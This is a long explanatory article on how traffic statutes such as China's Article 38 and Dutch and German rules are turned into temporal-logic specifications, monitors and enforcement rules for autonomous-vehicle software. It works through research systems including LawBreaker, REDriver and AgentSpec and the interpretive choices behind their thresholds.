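# Turning traffic law into rules that autonomous vehicles can execute

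## What it takes for a machine to follow a traffic law

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives for all or part of a journey. On public roads it has to obey local traffic law, which legislators wrote for people, in ordinary language, leaving much to the reader's eyesight and common sense. To make the software follow the law, engineers have to turn a sentence in a statute into a statement about speeds, positions and signals that a computer can evaluate, and then into an instruction that changes how the vehicle drives. Much of this work belongs to formal methods, a branch of computer science that began with checking programs and digital circuits against exact descriptions of correct behaviour. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* and found no consensus on how, or how far, autonomous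 vehicles should follow such rules.

### One duty: stopping at a red light

A duty is one thing that a traffic law requires or forbids in stated circumstances, and a single article of a statute may contain several duties. Stopping at a red light is one of the simplest. In Britain, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* define the red signal in one line as meaning that vehicles must not go past the stop line. Learner drivers need little more than that definition because they can work out the rest themselves.

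At a junction where several traffic lights are in view, drivers have to work out which one applies to them. Rule 56 of Victoria's *Road Safety Road Rules 2017*, in Australia, includes the example of a driver who enters a junction on green and then meets a red light on the road beyond, where a sign marks a second place to wait. A driver turning left through a slip lane has to stop only if the red light applies to the slip lane. People work this out at a glance, but a program needs a map that links each signal to its lanes, or a way to infer the link from camera images.

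Drivers also judge how near to the line to stop and how soon to start braking. The Victorian rule tells them to stop "as near as practicable to, but before reaching" the line, or the sign if there is no line, or the nearest traffic lights if there is neither. It gives no distance in metres. Under the British rule, amber has the same force as red unless the vehicle is so close to the line that it cannot safely stop before it. That depends on a braking rate, which the text does not give. Whether the vehicle can stop safely varies with its speed, the road surface and the car behind, and the driver has perhaps a second to decide.

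The exceptions to the duty to stop at a red light take up more text than the duty itself. In Britain, vehicles used for fire, ambulance, police, bomb-disposal and several other kinds of work may cross on red if waiting would hinder that work and crossing is unlikely to endanger anyone or force another driver to brake or swerve. A green arrow overrides the red for traffic going that way, and the provision does not apply to trams. Victoria lets drivers turn left on red after stopping, but only where a sign permits it. China's Article 38, as translated in *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), lets vehicles turn right on red if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Software that applied the Chinese exception in Britain would break the law.

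A vehicle can fail to obey a red light in several ways. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system under which an attentive human remains responsible for the driving. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists 18 complaints and one media report about red lights. They allege that vehicles did not stay stopped for the whole red phase, did not stop fully, or did not detect and display the correct signal. NHTSA also counted six reports of crashes after a vehicle had entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of the incidents, the vehicle appears to have stopped completely and then set off again, so a test that checked only whether it stopped would have passed it.

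### What the program has to work with

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose behaviour is being checked. Its software usually consists of separate modules that pass messages along a chain, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe in *μDrive*. A routing module chooses the route to the destination. A perception module turns readings from cameras and laser scanners into a description of the surroundings, such as vehicles, pedestrians and the colour of the traffic light. The planner decides the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a control module converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, has this design. The design suits legal rules because an engineer can alter the planner's settings or output without changing the other modules.

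To check whether a drive followed a law, a program needs a trace, which is a time-stamped record of positions, speeds, signals and weather at each step. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, and these are the columns that matter for a traffic light.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Light ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.01 | 44.00 | green |
| 2 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow |
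| 4 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow |
| 6 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow |
| 8 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red |

The vehicle slows throughout its approach, but not enough. At eight seconds the light is red and the vehicle is three-quarters of a metre past the line, still moving at about 14 km/h. It could have stopped, because it had more than 30 metres left when the light turned yellow, and stopping in that distance takes only gentle braking, at a steady deceleration of about 0.6 metres per second squared. A human driver would sense this without calculating, but a program can reach the same conclusion only after someone has specified what deceleration counts as safe.

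From the columns of a trace the engineer builds predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about one moment: "the light ahead is red", or "the speed is below 0.5 metres per second". In the table the light-is-red predicate is false in the first four rows and true in the last. Predicates alone cannot express a duty, since most duties concern what happens over time or only under certain conditions. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, supplies the missing words. Three of them carry most of the load:

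- "Always" requires a predicate to hold at every step. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) has the example "always stay below 50 km/h".
- "Eventually within" requires it to hold at some step before a deadline: the vehicle comes to a complete stop within five seconds.
- "If, then" makes one statement depend on another: if there is fog, then the fog lights and hazard lights are on.

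Together, they give the red-light duty roughly the form it has in REDriver. The vehicle's speed must always drop below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds if the light is red, the vehicle is less than two metres from the stop line and it is not turning right. A duty written as a formula that a program can evaluate on a trace is a specification. REDriver's version uses signal temporal logic, a language for measured quantities such as speed and distance.

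The "if" part, called the guard, determines when the duty applies. While the guard is false, the vehicle cannot break the specification, so a car passing a green light commits no red-light offence. Exceptions normally go into the guard too, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends for German traffic rules. This makes the guard the easiest place to get a law wrong. If the engineer leaves out the right-turn exception, the program reports offences that nobody committed, and if the engineer adds a condition that isn't in the law, the program misses real offences.

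A trace also contains only measured or assumed values. If perception mistakes a red light for a green one, the guard stays false and the formula still holds, even though the vehicle runs the red light. Sun and colleagues assume in REDriver that the sensor data are accurate, and Wang and colleagues leave perception errors outside the scope of μDrive. These choices are reasonable for studying rules, but they exclude one of the failures in the complaints to NHTSA.

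### Judging, monitoring and intervening

Engineers can use the same specification in three ways, which differ in how much of the trace is available and in what happens after a breach.

The easiest task is to check whether a recorded drive followed the law. The whole drive is available, the answer isn't needed immediately, and a mistake only wastes some of an engineer's time. In simulator testing, the software drives, the simulator records the drive, and a program afterwards evaluates the formula that represents the law.

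A monitor does the same for a drive in progress and reports whether the vehicle is meeting the specification, without intervening. If the law allows three seconds to stop, a monitor that looks only at the past may have to wait three seconds before it can report a breach, and by then the vehicle may be in the middle of the junction. REDriver deals with this by checking the vehicle's plan. The table above is a forecast that Sun and colleagues built from the planner's intended path and from predictions of what the light and the other road users would do, so the breach at eight seconds had not happened yet. Forecasting a breach gives the vehicle time to react, but the warning is only as reliable as the predictions.

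Changing what the vehicle does is the most demanding use. Sun and colleagues describe runtime enforcement as monitoring a running system and changing its behaviour as little as possible to keep it within stated requirements. Older systems mostly applied the emergency brake when a collision was near. That is not enough for traffic law, where the remedy may be to wait, change lane or start moving.

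An enforcement rule allows finer intervention. It is an executable rule with a trigger, conditions and an action that changes how the vehicle drives. Wang and colleagues give an example that is triggered when the vehicle approaches an intersection, sets an expected speed of 15 km/h from 100 metres out, and ends when the vehicle enters. They took the idea from the instruction in the California driver's handbook to be ready to slow down or stop at intersections. The rule does not refer to red lights or to any article of a statute. Slowing the approach makes several kinds of breach less likely, but an engineer still needs the specification to find out whether one occurred. An enforcement rule is therefore distinct from the duty behind it, and the two may not match one to one.

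### The order of the work

Getting from statute to enforcement rule takes five steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. Choose the provisions and settle what they mean. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving or basic junction rules, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) observe in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. For the red light, this is where someone decides that "at the light" means within two metres of the line.
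2. Write each duty as a formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* keeps two tasks apart here: putting the sentence into logical form, and giving each predicate a concrete meaning. A court that disagreed about the two metres would change a number and leave the logic as it was.
3. List the ways in which a vehicle can break the formula. At a yellow light, for example, a vehicle with room to stop may drive on, and a vehicle already at the line may hesitate when it should clear the junction.
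4. Attach an action that prevents the breach. Those two yellow-light failures need opposite remedies, braking and moving off, which is why the list has to come first.
5. Test. The engineer replays the situation with the rule switched on and evaluates the formula on the new trace.

Testing can catch a bad action but not a bad interpretation of the law, because the replay is checked against the formula produced in the first two steps. If two metres was the wrong reading of the law, a vehicle can pass every test and still drive unlawfully.

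### Five papers and two findings

One line of research, centred on Singapore Management University, covers all five steps, and Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun are co-authors of every paper in it. In *LawBreaker*, Sun and colleagues wrote Chinese traffic laws as formulas and automatically searched for situations in which Apollo breaks them; Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws they tested. *REDriver* checked the planner's intended path against such formulas during the drive and repaired the path when a breach was likely. *μDrive*, whose first author is at Zhejiang University, introduced a readable language for enforcement rules that adjust the planner's settings. In *FixDrive*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write μDrive rules from the record of a violation or near miss, since they regard repairing the path at the last moment as a last resort. In *AgentSpec*, Wang,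 Poskitt and Sun (2025) generalised the rule format to agents, meaning programs in which a language model chooses the actions, and tested it on code-writing software, a household robot and Apollo. For Apollo, they used the rules and law-breaking situations from FixDrive, which relies on LawBreaker's formulas, so a 2022 decision about what an article of Chinese traffic law means can still affect a result published in 2025.

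AgentSpec contains two findings about how widely such rules apply. Wang and colleagues needed six rules for eight violation scenarios, which are driving situations in a test set in which the vehicle breaks a specification. They explain the ratio by noting that "each legal requirement yielded only 1–2 violation scenarios". They also say that one of the six, a collision rule, covers situations beyond those in the dataset. It applies when the vehicle in front is closer than ten metres, regardless of the legal duty involved. Either finding could result from the logic of legal duties or from how the researchers put the eight scenarios together.

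## Choosing the provisions and settling what they mean

Sun and colleagues chose the laws for LawBreaker by working through China's regulations for implementing its Road Traffic Safety Law. They marked a provision as relevant if it constrained an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, describable if their specification language could express it, and testable if an existing simulator could simulate the situation it covers.

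| Part of the regulations | Relevant | Describable | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Vehicles | 40 | 37 | 21 |
| Highways | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 57 | 24 |

Only three provisions were too vague to express in the language. Article 65 requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, which no formula can list in advance. The other two are clauses of Article 48, one of which determines who has priority on mountain roads.

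Limits of the simulator and the vehicle's sensors ruled out 33 more provisions. LGSVL, the simulator that Sun and colleagues used, had no railway tracks in its maps, so they could not test the article on level crossings. It also had no traffic lights with arrows. Another clause requires the doors to be closed while the vehicle is moving, but Apollo has no sensor to detect this. All 12 highway provisions were excluded because there were no suitable maps. The remaining provisions mostly concern junctions, overtaking, speed and signalling. Any count of violations based on this selection therefore depends on what LGSVL could simulate in 2022 as well as on what Chinese law requires.

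The count also depends on what the researchers treated as one law. Their 24 "laws" are mostly clauses, and they come from 13 articles. Article 38, on traffic lights, counts as three laws, one for each colour, and Apollo broke all three. In total, Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, or eight of the 13 articles. Either way of counting is valid, but AgentSpec's remark that each legal requirement yielded one or two scenarios means little without knowing how much of the law one requirement covers.

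It can be hard to decide whether a provision binds the vehicle at all. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that road law has long had separate rules for the people who build cars and the people who drive them. An autonomous vehicle blurs that division. Rule 161 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, which makes little sense for a vehicle with rear-facing sensors. Drivers must also make sure that children in the car keep their seat belts fastened. If nobody is driving, that duty might pass to the nearest responsible adult, or to the software, which could keep the car from moving until the belts are fastened. McLachlan and colleagues regard this as a choice for legislators, and engineers who have to ship a vehicle before legislators decide will have to guess.

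### How vague words become numbers

Once a provision has been chosen, somebody has to decide what its words mean, and the statute alone is rarely enough. For German motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on the national traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty on which many national codes rest), court decisions, and advice from lawyers. The Convention is less concrete than the national code, which itself leaves much for the courts to interpret. Maierhofer and colleagues think this vagueness has a purpose, because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An autonomous vehicle records its surroundings, so it can use more exact rules.

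They extract a rule from these sources and restate it in plain language, including the situation in which it applies. Lawyers can check this version before the engineers define the predicates and assemble the formula.

Court rulings can help settle what a vague provision means. The German code allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being passed. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* takes its figure from court rulings, which put the minimum difference at 10 km/h when a truck is overtaking. No figure was found for cars, so the paper uses the same one by analogy. The predicate looks the same in both cases, although the rulings support the figure only for trucks.

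German courts had also settled that passing a vehicle is enough to count as overtaking. An earlier formalisation had required the driver to change lane first and move back afterwards. Under the courts' definition, the ban on overtaking on the right extends to a driver who stays in the right-hand lane and goes faster than the traffic to the left. The ruling therefore changed which drives count as breaches, although the wording of the traffic code stayed the same.

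Sometimes no source supplies a number. German drivers may leave the right-hand lane when traffic is dense enough to justify it, but *Formalizing Traffic Rules* found no density value that an autonomous vehicle could use. The paper defines dense traffic as a certain number of vehicles within a certain radius, but someone still has to choose both values.

Numbers chosen separately can also seem inconsistent. German law lets a driver pass a slow queue on the right at a slightly higher speed, and Maierhofer and colleagues set "slightly" at less than 5.55 metres per second, or 20 km/h. Since the threshold for "substantially higher" is 10 km/h, a car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is both slightly and substantially faster. The two phrases belong to different rules, so this isn't a contradiction, but a lawyer reading both specifications would probably ask about it.

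For other terms, engineers can start from physics. The code requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to pull up safely if it suddenly stops. Maierhofer and colleagues turn this into a formula for the minimum gap:

gap = v² / 2a − u² / 2b + v × t

Here v is the speed of the ego vehicle, a its hardest braking and t its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The first two terms compare the stopping distances of the two vehicles, and the third adds the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake. With their values (a = 10 and b = 10.5 metres per second squared, t = 0.3 seconds) and both vehicles at 100 km/h, a sufficient distance is about 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it is about 30 metres. The derivation is sound in both cases, but it replaces the question of what "sufficient"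 means with the question of what value t should have.

The choice of threshold also affects how many drivers appear to obey the law. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a sufficient distance and 78% kept to the speed limit, but 99.8% avoided impeding the traffic flow. Under that last rule, a vehicle with a clear road ahead was too slow only if it drove at least 54 km/h below its expected speed. Where there was no speed limit, that meant driving at about 78 km/h or less, a lenient standard for a motorway.

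None of these papers gives the choice to a public authority. Maierhofer and colleagues list their thresholds as "user-defined parameters", and Sun and colleagues let the user change how many time steps a vehicle has to react. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, makes the programmer responsible for capturing both the letter and the intent of the law in the program. Manas and colleagues want legal experts to validate the result, so that any threshold the engineers introduce is legally defensible. But a validated threshold is still a prediction about what a court would accept, and the manufacturer is most exposed if that prediction is wrong.

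### Required, forbidden and merely allowed

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one without requiring it. Nobody can therefore breach a permission by not using it. This distinction is easy to lose when translating law into executable rules, and Article 38 shows the consequences.

In the English translation that Sun and colleagues use, vehicles "are allowed to pass" when the light is green, but turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight on. The specification instead requires the vehicle to be moving within two time steps if the light is green, the vehicle is close to the junction and nobody with priority is ahead. A car that waits at the green light in that situation breaks the specification, even though the article only permits it to go.

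The one real duty in the clause, to avoid hindering others, appears only in the guard. When a pedestrian with priority is ahead, the guard is false and the formula imposes no requirement, so a car that turned across the pedestrian's path would satisfy it. The specification therefore misses the only offence in the translated article's green-light clause, and it also flags one that the article does not contain.

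The specification also turns two other permissions in the article into obligations. Under the article, vehicles past the stop line "can continue" on yellow, and vehicles turning right "can pass" on red if they hinder nobody. This brings the total to three of the specification's five parts.

At a red light, the article forbids vehicles to pass, while the specification requires them to come to a near standstill within three time steps. A car that meets one requirement usually meets the other, but a car that rolled over the line and stopped just beyond it would break the article and satisfy the specification.

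Sun and colleagues required the vehicle to move because they were looking for faults in Apollo, and software that stays stopped at a green light is faulty. They describe such behaviour as inefficient rather than dangerous. It may also break a different law. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of the Dutch rules, describes a self-driving Google car that Californian police stopped for going too slowly. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, and it was doing 24 in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Prakken observes that a speed limit forbids driving faster than the limit but does not permit driving at every speed below it. The car had kept to the limit but, in the view of the police, had broken a separate rule against impeding normal traffic.

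That rule applies only when slow driving holds up others, and it excuses a reduced speed that is necessary for safety. To catch a car dawdling at a green light, an engineer could write a specification for a duty of this kind, with a guard that refers to the traffic behind. The car could then wait indefinitely at a green light on an empty road without violating the specification.

Part of the difficulty comes from the formal language. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, has separate symbols for "must" and "may", but signal temporal logic has neither. A trace of a vehicle's behaviour either satisfies a formula or breaks it, so a permission can be expressed only as an exception to a duty, and a permission that is not an exception needs no formula. This matches the way Dutch law is drafted, which Prakken notes is mostly as obligations, with explicit permissions as exceptions.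 For example, drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, but cyclists may ride in pairs.

### A yellow light in China and in the Netherlands

The rules for a yellow light can differ between countries. Under Article 38, vehicles that have crossed the stop line may continue. The translated text doesn't mention vehicles that haven't reached the line, but Sun and colleagues infer that these vehicles should stop if they have room. Article 68 of the Dutch traffic rules requires drivers to stop unless they are so close to the light that stopping is "not reasonably possible". Britain has a similar exception for amber.

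Take a car approaching at 50 km/h. The answer depends on where it is when the light turns yellow.

| Position of the car | Braking needed to stop at the line | Dutch Article 68 | Chinese Article 38, as translated | Sun and colleagues' specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m before the line | 2.4 m/s² | must stop | no permission to continue | must stop |
| 10 m before the line | 9.6 m/s² | may continue | no permission to continue | must stop |
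| just past the line | none | may continue | may continue | must keep moving |

The two countries' rules give different results in the middle row. Stopping within 10 metres would take nearly all the braking that Maierhofer and colleagues assume their vehicle has, which is hardly reasonable with another car behind. A Dutch driver may therefore go through, but the Chinese text, read literally, makes no such exception, so a monitor built for one country would misjudge this case in the other.

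The specification also creates a problem at higher speeds, though not at walking pace. When the vehicle is within 3.5 metres of the line but not yet on it, the specification requires a near standstill within three time steps, whatever the speed. If a time step is one second, a car that enters this zone at 50 km/h and brakes evenly over the three seconds travels about 21 metres before it stops. It ends up about 17 metres beyond the line, probably in the middle of the junction, yet it has complied with this part of the specification.

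Changing the 3.5 in the Chinese specification would not be enough to adapt it to Dutch law, because the Dutch duty compares the car's distance from the line with the distance it needs to stop, which grows with the square of its speed. An engineer would have to decide how hard a driver can reasonably be expected to brake. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and 19 metres if it brakes at 5. A driver who is 25 metres from the line when the light changes may therefore continue if the engineer chooses 3, but must stop if the engineer chooses 5.

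### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

So far the interpreters have been researchers with time to consult court rulings. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment that tested how ordinary programmers handle a rule that seems to need no interpretation. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program that counted speeding violations during an hour-long commute and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes them as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The students had two weeks to write their programs, using speeds from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers put together by hand.

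The instructions for the three groups ranged from a bare request that the first group implement "the letter of the law" to a detailed written specification for the third. A lawyer and a computer scientist had checked the specification for accuracy, and the researchers also explained it aloud to the third group.

Some programs issued no tickets for the same hour of driving in which another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding is one offence or as many offences as there are readings, and whether to allow a tolerance, because a speed limit sign doesn't specify either. Even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit, the car had crept above it on hills. Police officers commonly overlook 5 or 10 mph, and some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs wrote far more tickets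 than any officer would.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

This was one commute, and the programmers were students without legal training, so their results may vary more than a professional team's would. They were also asked to punish speeding after the event, whereas a planner has to avoid it. A planner that never exceeds the limit doesn't need to know whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty. Researchers who count violations in a test do need to decide this, because a total means little unless they say whether they counted readings, episodes or whole drives.

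Legal training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) describes an experiment in which experts in law and in computer science, working alone or in teams, built tools to advise the public about a statute. The preliminary results again varied considerably. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Ben Green and colleagues conclude that the divide between the two disciplines makes translating law into code "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

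Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues concluded that details which look minor to a programmer can change the outcome so much that someone with rule-making authority should decide them. A standards body could do this for automated enforcement. They also wanted the code to remain open to examination. Two years later, in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) went further and argued that legislators had written many laws expecting enforcement to be lenient and leave room for discretion. If they are right, a program that applies the text exactly is stricter than the legislators intended.

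### Open texture and exceptions nobody listed

Better drafting might reduce the variation among programmers, but some lawyers have more fundamental doubts. However clear a legal term is in ordinary cases, new situations arise in which its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies. Lawyers call this open texture. Setting a number can make a vague term such as "substantially higher" precise, but it doesn't help with a case that nobody had in mind when choosing the number.

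Prakken finds less open texture in traffic law than in most other fields of law. Road users must coordinate within seconds and cannot reason from first principles at a junction, so legislators keep the rules concrete. Some terms are still open. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic around them. They may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency, and they must not make unnecessary noise.

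The greater difficulty is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions. It is also an unwritten exception to every specific rule, because an action the rules permit or even require becomes unlawful if it would endanger people. An engineer can copy every listed exception into a guard and still leave this one out, because when it applies depends on circumstances that nobody has described yet.

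Rules can also conflict. Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction but requires them to obey a police officer who tells them to stop in one. The legislators foresaw this conflict and gave the officer priority. They did not foresee every conflict, and in 2002 the Supreme Court had to decide that the duty to give way when making a special manoeuvre, such as pulling out or reversing, overrides the other priority rules. In Germany, *Formalizing Traffic Rules* found that the duty to let vehicles merge in turn where a lane ends contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, and that the code doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. An autonomous vehicle's program must therefore specify in advance which rule takes priority.

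Liability law adds expectations that are not listed in the traffic rules. When a motor vehicle hits a cyclist or pedestrian, Dutch courts almost always hold its owner liable, and they expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. In one case the court remarked that it is not unusual for cyclists in a city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights. A vehicle programmed only with the traffic code would have no rule telling it to anticipate them.

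The best answer to these objections is that developers interpret the law anyway, and a written interpretation can be corrected. They often test vehicles against collections of scenarios that the vehicles must handle. Prakken cites a warning that such a collection contains an unwritten interpretation of the law, which makes it hard to tell whether that interpretation is incomplete or oversimplified. An explicit specification linked to its legal source can be checked, and updated when the law changes. It may also help legislators find conflicts in their own rules, as with the German merging rule.

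Several groups already work in this way. Maierhofer and colleagues publish their rules beside plain-language versions, and invite developers and lawyers to submit their own rules. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes a method in which a lawyer and a programmer sit at one computer and turn a statute into code together, agreeing on each passage. They can keep the statute's text in comments next to the code that implements it, so that later readers can compare the two. The criticisms of Article 38 above were possible only because Sun and colleagues published the translated article and the formula together.

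This reply is strongest for vague terms, where a court's correction may mean changing a single number. It is weaker for unlisted exceptions, because a reviewer can compare a formula with the text of a statute but not with a situation that neither covers. People tend to discover such gaps only after a vehicle encounters one, and the documentation then helps them correct the specification for later vehicles.

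## Writing a duty as a formula

Article 38 has one numbered clause for each colour of light. In the Chinese text of the regulations, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法实施条例* (2017), a separate paragraph after those clauses lets vehicles turn right on red, provided they do not hinder the vehicles and pedestrians that the signals have released. The English translation in LawBreaker puts this permission in the red-light clause and omits "released". Without that word, a driver turning right on red must avoid hindering everyone, not only those who have a signal to go.

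To turn the text into formulas, Sun and colleagues use a language based on STL. Its smallest formulas are yes-or-no variables, such as "the light is red", and comparisons, such as speed > 0.5. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are these:

- ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ, meaning "not φ", "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ".
- φ U[a,b] ψ, or "until": ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b time steps from now, and φ holds up to that moment.
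- F[a,b] φ, or "eventually": φ holds at some moment in the interval.
- G[a,b] φ, or "always": φ holds at every moment in the interval.

The last two are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ means "true until φ", and G[a,b] φ means ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace. "If φ, then ψ", written φ → ψ, means ¬φ ∨ ψ, so a vehicle cannot break a specification while its guard, φ, is false.

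### Article 38 in five parts

In this language Article 38 becomes five conditional formulas.

| Light | Guard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | stop line or junction within 2 m; no vehicle or pedestrian with priority ahead | F[0,2] speed > 0.5 |
| Yellow | vehicle on the stop line, or lane number 0 | F[0,2] speed > 0.5 |
| Yellow | stop line within 3.5 m but not yet reached; lane number above 0 | F[0,3] speed < 0.5 |
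| Red | stop line or junction within 2 m; not turning right | F[0,3] speed < 0.5 |
| Red | stop line or junction within 2 m; turning right; no vehicle or pedestrian with priority ahead | F[0,2] speed > 0.5 |

Each row needs an "always" in front of it, and the whole article is the five rows joined by "and". Written out, the fourth row is:

G( red ∧ (line within 2 m ∨ junction within 2 m) ∧ ¬turning right → F[0,3] speed < 0.5 )

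The G makes the program test the condition at every step, and each step where the guard holds starts a new three-step deadline. A lane number of 0 presumably means the vehicle is already inside the junction, which has no numbered lanes.

The article contains none of these numbers. The two metres define what counts as "at" the light. The alternative condition, a junction within two metres, covers junctions without a stop line. It has some support in Article 51 of the same regulations, which requires vehicles to wait outside the junction if there is no line. The 3.5-metre zone suits only slow vehicles, because a vehicle braking at 4 metres per second squared can stop within it only from about 19 km/h or less. Vehicles get two time steps to set off and three to stop.

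The 0.5 separates moving from standing still, since a measured speed is rarely exactly zero. LawBreaker measures speed in kilometres per hour. Sun and colleagues kept the 0.5 when they reused the red-light clause in REDriver, but they measured speed in metres per second, which makes the threshold 3.6 times higher. A car creeping towards a red light at 1 km/h therefore counts as moving in LawBreaker but as stationary in REDriver.

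The length of a time step also affects whether the guard becomes true. At 50 km/h a car covers two metres in about 0.14 seconds. If the trace has one row per second, the car can be ten metres before the line in one row and almost four metres past it in the next, and the guard may never become true. REDriver replaces "line within 2 m ahead" with a distance to the line of less than 2, which stays true when the distance turns negative, so the guard applies to this car. But it may also apply to a car that entered lawfully on green and is still in the junction when the light turns red. Whether it does depends on how soon the software switches to the next stop line and the next light.

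### Robustness

A formula is either true or false on a trace, but engineers often want to know how close a vehicle came to breaking it. Robustness answers this with a number. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

- For x < c the robustness is c − x, and for x > c it is x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
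- For "φ until ψ", take each moment in the interval and find the smaller of two numbers: ψ's value then, and φ's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest result.

Suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h and the specification is G(speed < 60). At each moment the robustness of speed < 60 is 60 minus the current speed. If the car's top speed on the drive is 50, the smallest of these values is 10, so the robustness of the whole specification is 10. A top speed of 65 would give −5. LawBreaker's search scores the formula for a breach, so the sign is reversed. In Sun and colleagues' example, a car that reaches 85 where the limit is 80 scores +5.

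For the red-light rule, a falling score is a weak warning on its own. In the trace from the first section, a car approaches a light that turns yellow and then red. Under REDriver's definition, the five rows score 42, 28.7, 17.2, 6.2 and 0. The first four scores are the distance in metres to the two-metre zone, so they fall as the car approaches, whatever the light is doing.

The last score is 0, although the car is over the line on red and still moving, because of how REDriver scores categories. It codes yellow as 0, green as 1 and red as 2, and scores "the light is red" as minus the difference between the current code and 2. That statement can score at most 0, so the guard can never score above 0, and the conditional formula can never score below it. A car that drives through on green has a lowest score of 1, and the one-point difference between this lawful crossing and the unlawful one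 comes from the colour codes. A program using this definition has to treat 0 as a breach. LawBreaker's search does the equivalent by counting a violation as found once the formula for the breach scores 0 or more.

Combining different units causes another difficulty. The definition takes the larger or smaller of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second, so changing a unit can change which of them determines the result. If the engineer converts the thresholds as well, the answer to whether the car broke the rule stays the same, but the measure of how close it came to breaking it may change.

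### Variables from the driver's seat

Each formula for Article 38 works at any junction because its variables describe what a driver would see ahead: the light, the stop line, a pedestrian with priority. AVUnit, the language Sun and colleagues use to describe their test scenarios, also lets users write specifications, but from a global point of view. Users have to know the identifier of each traffic light and the positions of the vehicles, and they have to write a new specification for every map.

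This is possible because a separate library works out the variables from the messages sent by the simulator and the driving software. To decide whether a pedestrian with priority is ahead, the library calculates the area in front of the vehicle from its position and direction. It checks whether a pedestrian is in that area and, if so, whether the pedestrian is close enough to a crossing to be likely to use it. A pedestrian already on a crossing counts as ahead within five metres. Another setting adapts the priority variables to countries where drivers sit on the other side of the car.

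The formulas are short because the library contains part of the legal interpretation. Article 52, on junctions without lights, has four clauses about who goes first. LawBreaker covers the last three in one formula, using a variable for whether a vehicle with priority is ahead. A lawyer who read only that formula would not learn which vehicles have priority. An error in how the library determines priority would also affect every formula that uses the variable.

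### Auditing the listing

The listing turns three permissions into duties. Article 51 offers some support for doing this with the green light, because it requires vehicles to pass "in turn" when the signal allows them to go. That phrase is more about order than promptness, but it is closer to an obligation than anything in Article 38.

The missing duty not to hinder others is a more serious problem, and a car can break it unnoticed. For example, a car turns left on green at 18 km/h. Fifteen metres beyond the stop line, a pedestrian with a green signal is crossing the road that the car is turning into. When the car is at the stop line, the pedestrian is too far away to count as ahead, so the guard of the green row is true, and the car meets the requirement because it is moving. When the car comes within five metres of the crossing, the pedestrian counts as ahead and the guard becomes false.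 The yellow and red rows do not apply. The car therefore satisfies all five rows, even though the pedestrian has to jump back.

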